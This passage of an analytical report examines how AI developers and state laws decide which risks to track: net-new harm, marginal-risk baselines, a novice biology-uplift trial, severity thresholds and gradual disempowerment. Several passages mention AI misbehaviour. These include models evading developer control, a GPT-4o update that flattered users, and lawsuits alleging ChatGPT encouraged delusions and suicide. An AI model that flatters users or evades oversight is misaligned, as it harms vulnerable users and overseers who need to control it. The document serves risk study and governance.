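OpenAI can have a good test for a risk and still not track it because the harm is not net new, meaning that people could already cause it in the same way without frontier AI. This criterion is appealing because holding back a model does not prevent harm that would have happened anyway. But almost every harm in the safety frameworks is old in some sense, so whether a harm counts as net new depends largely on how a developer describes it and what the developer uses for comparison.

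### Four ways a familiar harm can be new

A familiar harm can be new in kind, scale or cost, or in who can cause it. An engineered pathogen unlike any that exists would be new in kind. Harm is new in scale when the same attack happens far more often, which is one of the worries behind OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity. A break-in would be new in cost if it once took a team of specialists several months and now took a few hundred dollars of computing. Harm is new in who can cause it when people who lacked the necessary skill can get that skill from a model.

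Anthropic's policy includes a "non-novel" threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Suppose one person in a million would release a dangerous pathogen if they could. The expected number of such people is 0.01 among 10,000 trained specialists, but 10 among 10 million science graduates. A model that gave the graduates the specialists' skills would therefore create a serious new risk even if nobody invented a new weapon.

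Anthropic applied this threshold in its safety report for Claude Mythos 5, treating the model as able to help with non-novel weapons, and did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. A model reaches the separate threshold for novel weapons if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

Each kind of novelty needs its own evidence. A trial with novices can show whether a model enables more people to cause a harm, but not whether experts could now create something unprecedented. Counts of real attacks can show a change in scale, but only after the attacks have begun.

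The criterion also leaves much to the developer, who writes the description of the harm and can make nearly any risk count as old by describing it broadly or as new by describing it narrowly. The same crime could be described as "fraud", which is ancient, or as "fraud by cloned voice at a few cents a call", which is recent. This choice of description is part of the dispute in "Persuasion and manipulation as a disputed case".

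### Three baselines

Added risk is the difference between two probabilities:

Added risk = P(harm with the model) − P(harm at the baseline)

A developer could compare its model with the tools available in a fixed year, with its previous model, or with the models that rivals offer today.

OpenAI uses fixed baseline years, 2021 for biology and 2024 for self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so any help those models gave is part of the baseline.

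The main advantage of a fixed baseline, such as 2021, is that the developer cannot quietly move it. But it becomes less reliable with age because other technology improves too. If cheaper laboratory equipment makes a weapon easier to build, a comparison with 2021 would wrongly attribute the change to AI. A baseline of today's tools without AI would isolate AI's effect better, but it gets harder to construct as search engines and other software come with AI built in.

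Safety reports often compare a new model with the developer's earlier ones. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Sonnet 5, and also checked both models against the thresholds in its policy. The reasoning is sound if the earlier model was safe enough and the new one is no more dangerous. Problems start when the new model is judged to be slightly more dangerous. For example, Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A model that is no more capable can also add risk by being cheaper or easier to get.

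When developers use rivals' models as the baseline, even a very dangerous model can have close to zero added risk if someone else already offers one like it.

### How small steps add up

Imagine that attempts at some kind of misuse succeed 10% of the time with the tools of 2021. A developer then makes ten releases, and each raises the success rate by 5% over the one before. The first takes it from 10% to 10.5%, which hardly seems worth a meeting. After ten releases the rate is 10% × 1.05¹⁰, or about 16.3%. If a rival's current model gives a success rate of 16%, the three baselines produce these results for the tenth release:

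| Baseline | Success rate at the baseline | Success rate with the tenth release | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 10% | 16.3% | 63% |
| Developer's previous model | 15.5% | 16.3% | 5% |
| Rival's current model | 16% | 16.3% | 2% |

All three figures are correct. But if the developer had promised to investigate any release that raised the success rate by more than 10%, the fixed baseline would have triggered an investigation at the second release. The previous-model baseline would never have triggered one.

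Small steps are also much harder to detect. An experiment would need around 58,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 10.5% success rate from a 10% one at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 16.3% from 10% would take about 450 per group. A developer that tested each release against the last could honestly report no significant difference ten times while the success rate rose from 10% to 16.3%.

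The simplest remedy is to move the baseline only after a full assessment, so that small changes accumulate until they trigger one. Anthropic's 2024 policy worked roughly this way, requiring a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements since training, however small each one was. Under the current policy, Anthropic publishes a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. This also lets small changes accumulate, although Anthropic decides what "significantly" means.

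### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory how much AI models add to what novices can do with ordinary tools. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to have internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked, which is close to a baseline of today's tools without AI.

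The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so a poor result should not be due to blocked answers. The staff who judged the work did not know who had used AI.

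The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This interval is so wide that it is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. The 63% increase in the example of ten releases is also well within it.

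Some results suggested that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than one chosen in advance.

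Those low completion rates are the trial's biggest weakness. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It also covered only part of what a real attacker would have to do, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for help, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

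The result still surprised people who study the subject. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict it. Their median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it, and the virologists among them expected 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems a sensible adjustment for one small trial.

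### What the trial supports now

The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn large numbers of novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is also good evidence that high scores on biology questions can exaggerate a model's usefulness at the bench. It does not show that those models added no risk, because it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The trial provides much less evidence about the models on sale in December 2026. One of the researchers who ran it noted in a METR post (2026) that four new frontier models launched while it was under way. The newest model participants could use, Claude Opus 4.1, arrived four days before the trial ended. Developers have released several generations since, and nobody can assume a novice would get the same help from them.

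The results also cover only one kind of user and one kind of work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, whom the trial did not study.

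Some researchers doubt that laboratory skill was ever much of a barrier. Shortly before the trial results, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments may create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge, the know-how people learn by doing, as a barrier. Their case study was a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial gives their view mixed support. Very few participants completed the whole sequence, but far more than expected could grow cells even without AI.

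That surprise shows why developers need to measure more than the risk their models add. If novices can learn a dangerous technique from YouTube, an AI model adds less risk, but the world is in more danger than experts had thought.

METR's post recommends running such trials about twice a year and preparing safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is small next to the cost of a frontier model. The post allows for somewhat higher risk between trials, but only if the developer can tighten its safeguards afterwards. A developer can't do this once other people have their own copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work.

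### From open models to company policy

The argument from marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Critics worried that anyone could download a model, remove its safeguards and use it to plan attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure was how much these models added to existing risk. In their six-step framework, summarised in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an analyst specifies the threat, examines the existing risk, examines the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions.

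Kapoor and colleagues were mostly asking for better evidence. They found that the research of the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models compared with older technology, not that the risk was low. Two and a half years later, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with older technology. It adds that a comparison made at release cannot settle how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune an open model in ways that weaken its protections.

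When a company uses the argument to justify its own release, it needs four claims:

1. The risk from a release is the difference between the world with it and the world without it.
2. Anyone who would misuse the model could use another one instead.
3. The release therefore adds little risk.
4. A developer is responsible only for the risk it adds.

The case for comparing the world with a release to the world without it is hard to reject, but the comparison is easy to apply too narrowly. It should include rivals' reactions as effects of the release. Rivals may launch sooner because a competitor has launched, or relax their own safeguards because a competitor has relaxed its own.

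The claim about substitutes needs evidence that companies often lack. A rival's model is a full substitute only if it is as capable, cheap, easy to get and poorly guarded. An attacker may still fail with a slightly weaker model. The developer with the best model cannot make this claim about abilities that only its model has.

If the substitutes are real, one release adds little to the risk at that moment, but a long series of releases may still add significant risk, as the ten-release example illustrates.

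The claim about responsibility is a moral one, and many people reject it in other settings. A shop that sells alcohol to children isn't excused because the shop next door would have served them. But if holding back prevents no harm and gives up real benefits, it is hard to say whom it helps. The disagreement is partly about whether a developer should be held responsible for its marginal risk or for its absolute risk, meaning all the risk its model poses after safeguards, whatever others do.

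### What the companies allow themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic both have rules for when a rival behaves recklessly. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, subject to conditions. Anthropic's rules apply when the industry's models pose a high absolute risk and Anthropic is justifying going ahead partly by comparison with rivals.

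| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must establish | It has rigorously confirmed the rival's conduct, and lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, and what benefits come from continuing |
| Limit on weakening safeguards | They must stay more protective than the rival's | It keeps at least its current ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons |
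| Extra approval | None specified | Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the comparison plays a major role |
| Disclosure | It must announce the change and share information showing that it is still more protective | It must acknowledge significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is limited, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |

OpenAI's rule sets a minimum for its safeguards, but that minimum depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more careful than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst cases, although it relies on OpenAI's own judgement about marginal risk.

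A less conspicuous part of OpenAI's framework has no such conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for any release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. Rivals' conduct could therefore influence an ordinary release without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered a requirement. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August may change all of this.

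Anthropic's rules focus on who decides and what the public learns. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve a Risk Report. The argument from marginal risk requires the consent of the board and the trust, an oversight body outside the company's management, which makes it harder to use. Under the disclosure rule, Anthropic should not describe its models as low-risk just because other companies' models are equally dangerous. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz welcomed its coverage of both absolute and marginal risk. The section "What developers must report" covers these reports in more detail.

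Anthropic's current rules are more permissive than its first ones. Williams and Freund traced the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Both versions started from strong commitments that Anthropic could lower if others did not match them. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic starts from weaker commitments and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

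Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that the old escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Under the new rules, Anthropic can admit that the total risk is high and still go ahead. That is more honest, but they expect an admission of unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would have.

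### When every developer makes the argument

The obvious objection is that every developer can make this argument at the same time. Take three developers with similar models and weak safeguards, and suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe through misuse depends on how many of them stay weak:

- with none, 1%;
- with one, 9%;
- with two, 9.5%;
- with all three, 10%.

Most of the danger comes from the first weak model, because an attacker needs only one. Each of the three developers can truthfully argue that strengthening its own safeguards would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, from 10% to 9.5%. Those reductions add up to 1.5 points, but if all three developers acted, the risk would fall by 9 points. Even though each developer has estimated its marginal risk correctly, 7.5 of those 9 points are attributed to no one. "Harms below a severity threshold" covers a related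 problem, in which many small harms add up.

Anthropic replies that restraint by one company might not make the world safer. If careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence policy. In the example, this reply is largely correct about misuse. One developer acting alone barely reduces the risk, and two acting together reduce it only to 9%. However, Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", and a company has a strong interest in claiming that the world needs it at the frontier.

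The reply also covers only the direct effect of restraint. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. They add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

A better response is a conditional promise, in which each developer agrees to strengthen its safeguards if the others do. Anthropic has made a version of this promise for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can contain catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying its own work if necessary. If it is clearly ahead, it will require a strong argument for safety regardless, which makes sense because a leader has no equally capable rival to match. The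 weakness is that the matching promise depends on all of those competitors, so one holdout releases Anthropic from it. In the example, one holdout is also enough to keep the risk at 9%.

The argument about rivals is much weaker if the danger comes from the models themselves. An attacker who cannot use one model may switch to another, but one company's misaligned model does not substitute for another's. If three developers' models each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 3%, and one developer's restraint would reduce it by almost one percentage point. OpenAI's rule nonetheless applies to every Tracked Category, including self-improvement, where the main concern is losing control of the AI system itself.

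## Harms below a severity threshold

A developer may set a risk aside because no single outcome looks bad enough, even if the risk is clearly new and easy to measure. A severity threshold is the amount of harm, usually in deaths or money, below which a risk falls outside a framework or law. OpenAI and the legislators of two American states have chosen thresholds that differ by a factor of at least 40. Whether a risk meets a threshold can depend more on how they add harms together than on the number they choose.

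### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the highest bar, at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. California set a much lower one in SB 53, its law on frontier models. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

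- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model, an exclusion similar to OpenAI's "net new" criterion.

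The threshold in California's bill fell from more than 100 people in July 2025 to 50 by September, according to two analyses for the California State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act changed in the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed the Act's threshold as 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damages. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that version and adopted California's definition almost word for word. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

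OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses similar figures but mentions only fatalities, not serious injuries. It gives them as an example of what systemic risk includes, so other harms could also qualify. Anthropic gives no number and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It deals with legal definitions in separate documents. Its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, comes closest to a figure.

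| Document | People | Money | Do separate incidents add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | No, in the example given |
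| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | Not specified |

"Economic damage" covers more than damage to "property". If an attack on a payment system stopped people from spending for a month, the lost output would be economic damage, but much of it would not be damage to property.

California's severity threshold may also stay unchanged for a long time. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. AGORA's copy of the law does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the threshold, in this review.

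### What "single incident" leaves out

Suppose frontier models contribute to 200 separate incidents in one year, each of which kills 20 people. In total 4,000 people die, but none of the incidents would meet the definition in California or New York because each kills fewer than 50 people, while a single accident that killed 51 could meet it.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher, but it might cover harm that the lower one excludes, because its definition does not mention incidents and 4,000 deaths is "thousands". OpenAI already reasons partly in these terms, since it worries about more frequent cyberattacks, which are many events rather than one. But the harm can again fall below the threshold if it is divided among several companies. If five developers' models each contributed to 40 of the incidents, each developer's share would be 800 deaths, and each could argue that its own models fell short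 of the threshold.

Neither state defines "single incident". If an unsupervised model broke into 30 hospitals over a month and caused two deaths at each, grouping the events by cause would give one campaign with 60 deaths, while grouping them by place would give 30 incidents, all far below the threshold. Insurers faced this problem after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They spent years in court with the World Trade Center's leaseholder over whether the two plane strikes were one occurrence or two, because billions of dollars depended on the answer.

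Under the state laws, even a single death or injury counts as a "critical safety incident" if it results from a loss of control over a model or from theft of the model's weights. This category matters for the reporting duties covered in "What developers must report", but it applies after something has gone wrong. The 50-person definition determines which risks a developer has to assess in advance.

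Adding incidents together would require a time period, which none of these documents provides. A harm that kills ten people a year will eventually kill 4,000, but only after 400 years. A threshold for accumulated harm therefore has to be a rate, such as deaths per year.

### One scale for small and large events

Engineers who manage dams, chemical plants and nuclear power stations have long had to compare frequent small accidents with rare large ones. One of their tools is the frequency–fatality curve, or F-N curve. For each number of deaths N, it shows F(N), the expected number of events per year that kill at least N people.

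Imagine a technology with three kinds of accident:

| Kind of accident | Expected number per year | Deaths in each | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small incident | 200 | 20 | 4,000 |
| Large accident | 0.1 | 500 | 50 |
| Pandemic | 0.0001 | 10 million | 1,000 |

At N = 10, the curve is at about 200 events a year, because all three kinds kill at least ten people. It falls to about 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.0001 at N = 1,000. All three kinds appear on one chart, and none is excluded for being too small.

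The curve also contains the total:

Expected deaths per year = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

This works because an accident with 20 deaths adds to F(N) at every N from 1 to 20, so it enters the sum 20 times. The total here is 5,050 deaths a year. A rule that covered only incidents with more than 50 deaths would leave out 4,000 of those deaths, or 79%.

A regulator can then draw a line on the chart to mark which frequencies are too high. As Burnup and Smith explain, safety assessors usually divide risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and a middle region that people tolerate only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. One influential point on the chart comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's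 law also uses the number 50, but instead of setting a frequency, it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

Engineers often extend such a point into a line by allowing a tenth of the frequency for ten times the deaths. From HSE's point this gives F(N) = 0.01/N, under which a 20-death accident would be tolerable once in 2,000 years. The 200 small incidents a year are about 400,000 times as frequent. HSE had a single industrial site in mind, not a technology used worldwide, so the comparison only illustrates the method. Anyone applying the method to AI would have to decide whether the line covered one model, one company or the whole industry.

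They would also need data. McCann and Lundqvist (2022), in *F-N Curves for Public Safety Risks Associated with Dam Failures*, note that historical data has served as the benchmark for today's guidelines on tolerable risk. AI has a short history, and there is no complete count of the deaths it has contributed to. A register of such deaths could supply the left-hand side of the curve if it had consistent rules for what counts as one event and how much of it to attribute to AI. Including non-fatal injuries would be more contentious, because someone would have to decide, for example, how many psychotic episodes are as bad as one death.

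The right-hand side is much harder. Extending HSE's line to a pandemic that kills 10 million people would require a frequency below one in a billion years, and nobody can show that an AI model meets that standard. Even levee engineers distrust their methods well before that point. US Army Corps of Engineers guidance (USACE, 2019) calls for close scrutiny when a levee failure would kill 1,000 or more people and its estimated probability is one in a million a year or less. Even thousands of small incidents, such as cases of AI-assisted fraud, would be almost no help in estimating the chance of a pandemic, because the causes are so different.

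Publishing rough curves with wide ranges might still be worthwhile. HSE held that people should have an accurate account of important industrial risks, rejecting some experts' view that risk estimates for nuclear power were too uncertain and difficult for the general public.

F-N curves would solve the problem of the 200 incidents, but they cover only events. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for major chemical sites, quotes a description of societal risk as "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A harm that spreads through a population without an identifiable accident has no obvious place on an F-N curve. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages dams, uses two other measures, which its *Public Protection Guidelines Rationale* calls annualized loss of life and annual probability of failure. Annualized loss of life could include diffuse harm if someone could estimate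 that harm.

### The case for a high bar

Rare disasters may account for most of the expected harm. In the example above, a pandemic with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year contributes 1,000 expected deaths. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it contributes 10,000, and the small incidents fall from 79% of the total to 28%. The pandemic and the small incidents contribute equally when the chance is 1 in 2,500. Whether a high threshold directs effort to the largest part of the harm therefore depends on the pandemic's probability, which is the least certain number in the calculation (see "Choosing between risks when probabilities are unknown").

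Disasters also give people less opportunity to learn. After the tenth of 200 similar incidents, a developer can change its model and a legislature can pass a law, which may prevent the other 190, but a pandemic gives them no such opportunity.

Smaller harms can also be handled in other ways. People who suffer them can sue, regulators can act against false claims about a product, and legislators can write narrower rules. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) observed that some states were considering frontier bills like California's while others concentrated on uses such as companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Anthropic similarly leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Holding back a whole model would often be a clumsy response to a problem that a developer could fix by changing one product.

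This part of the argument depends on whether someone else is in fact dealing with the smaller harms quickly enough.

### Distress among chatbot users

Chatbots and mental health provide a good test, because the number of users is enormous and any deaths happen one at a time. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* how many people show signs of serious distress when they use ChatGPT. It had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives these approximate numbers:

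| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably.

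These are counts of people in distress, and ChatGPT did not necessarily harm any of them. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will receive messages from many such people. The table shows how many vulnerable people a bad reply could reach.

Suppose that ChatGPT's replies lead one more person in every 100,000 of those 1.2 million to die by suicide each week. That would be 12 more deaths a week, or about 620 a year. OpenAI's estimates are compatible with that increase, but also with an equal decrease, which would save about 620 lives a year.

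To separate distress from harm, researchers need to compare people who used a chatbot with similar people who did not, or who used it differently. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. However, they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

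Individual cases can offer more direct evidence if a transcript shows what a model wrote to someone before a death. Some of these cases are now in court. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits show what the states believe they can prove, but they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

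The suits give some support to the claim that ordinary law handles smaller harms, since the states did not need a catastrophe to act. But Florida sued about three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, when OpenAI had already replaced the original model many times. SB 53 offers little help because suicides in separate homes would probably count as separate incidents, and encouraging suicide, which is its own crime in California, is not on the law's list of crimes.

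OpenAI moved faster than the states. Its baseline safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and in the October 2025 post it announced that it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies for future models. In difficult conversations about suicide, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. On emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. These tests grade the model's replies and don't measure what happened to the person afterwards, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Still, OpenAI built usable tests for harms that its Preparedness Framework leaves out.

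OpenAI did not set a score that would delay a release, so these harms fall somewhere between a Tracked Category and ordinary product policy. It had made a broader promise a few months earlier, after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when it had only proxy measurements or qualitative signs. That standard of evidence is much less demanding than the "measurable" criterion, and it applies to harms that OpenAI considers less severe.

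A high severity threshold seems defensible for deciding which risks get the most expensive testing, but it is a poor reason not to count the other risks. A developer that relies on ordinary law to handle smaller harms should at least estimate their yearly total, because together they can do as much damage as a disaster without any one event attracting much notice.

### Immediate, or impossible to undo

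OpenAI's fifth criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, can exclude a slow harm however large it grows. A sensible reason for this is that waiting for better evidence does relatively little harm when damage builds up gradually and people can repair it.

The criterion is difficult to apply to a harm made up of many smaller ones, because OpenAI's wording allows the "outcome" to be either a single harm or the total. A death is immediate and permanent, so a single suicide would seem to satisfy both conditions. But a toll of thousands over several years builds up gradually, and the developer could stop it from growing by changing the model.

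A feasible remedy may also go unused. Unleaded petrol could have prevented lead poisoning from car exhausts, yet drivers somewhere in the world were buying leaded petrol from the 1920s until 2021. An assessor in 1925 could have correctly said that a chemical remedy existed. It would be more useful to ask whether people are likely to notice and correct the damage before it becomes entrenched. With the flattering version of GPT-4o, they did so within days. Emotional reliance is a harder case, because users who depend on a chatbot may be the least likely to complain about it.

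### When damage outpaces repair

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives the most general argument against looking only for sudden catastrophes. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh's example combines manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights, each of which makes the others harder to deal with.

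The eventual collapse would easily meet OpenAI's fifth criterion because nobody could undo it, but the harms contributing to it probably would not. A developer that assessed manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption separately might find none of them severe enough and never assess the combination.

The obvious objection is that societies repair themselves. Engineers patch software, and people learn to distrust fake videos. Small harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people can deal with them. A simple model makes the condition clearer. Let D be the damage to a society's resilience, h the new damage each year and r the share that people repair each year:

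Next year's D = (1 − r) × D + h

Damage then settles at h/r. With five points of new damage a year and 25% repaired, it settles at 20. If collapse becomes likely above 30, this society is safe indefinitely. If AI doubles the new damage to ten points a year, damage heads towards 40 and passes 30 in the third year. If new damage stays at five but AI halves the repair rate, for instance by undermining the news media and public agencies that notice problems, damage also heads towards 40 but passes 30 in the sixth year.

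Nobody knows these numbers for any real society, or whether a single score for resilience makes sense. Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't estimate how fast either process runs. It also offers little help with ranking risks, because almost any social harm could contribute to a future collapse. It does give a good reason to monitor how quickly people are repairing damage, which no test of a model before release can measure.

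### Losing influence without losing money

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more specific slow route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence gives people influence beyond their votes and purchases. If AI systems do most of the work more cheaply, institutions can function without much human participation and have less reason to look after human interests.

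Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. They argue that the losses would reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and those laws could speed up the replacement of people. No AI system would have to seize power or deceive anyone. Each step could be a reasonable decision by a manager or official under competitive pressure, yet people might end up unable to recover their influence.

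If this happened, it would be irremediable, so OpenAI's fifth criterion would not exclude it, but the severity criterion might. People could lose political and economic influence without anyone dying, at least at first, and total output could grow rapidly throughout. A definition of severity based on deaths and economic losses could therefore miss the harm. Anthropic's reference to "fundamental destabilization of global systems" fits the scenario better, although none of the thresholds in its policy is about people losing influence.

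One objection is that AI systems that reliably did what their users wanted would prevent the process, because people could ask them to watch for a loss of influence and help resist it. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because competition could still push users to replace people even if every system did what its user wanted. A company that kept its human managers might lose to one that did not. This answer is fairly convincing for companies, but less so for governments, which can change the rules of competition.

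Critics can also point out that people without economic power sometimes have political power. In most rich countries, retired people do little paid work but have considerable political influence. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these societies still depend on other people's work, so the influence of retired people is weak evidence about a society that needs no human work. No such society has existed, so the disagreement is difficult to settle with evidence.

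Someone who accepts the whole argument might still not want it to block a release. Most of the harm would come from how thousands of organisations use AI over many years, and delaying one model by a few months would hardly change that. The useful evidence would come from outside the laboratory, such as the share of national income that goes to workers or the number of official decisions that no person reviews. None of OpenAI's five Research Categories covers such evidence, because they all describe what a model can do or tends to do.

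## Persuasion and manipulation as a disputed case

Until April 2025, OpenAI had a rule that could hold back a model for being too persuasive. Five months after OpenAI dropped it, Google DeepMind adopted a similar one. Neither company had much evidence about large-scale harm, but the evidence on how well chatbots persuade people has since become strong.

### OpenAI's first scale

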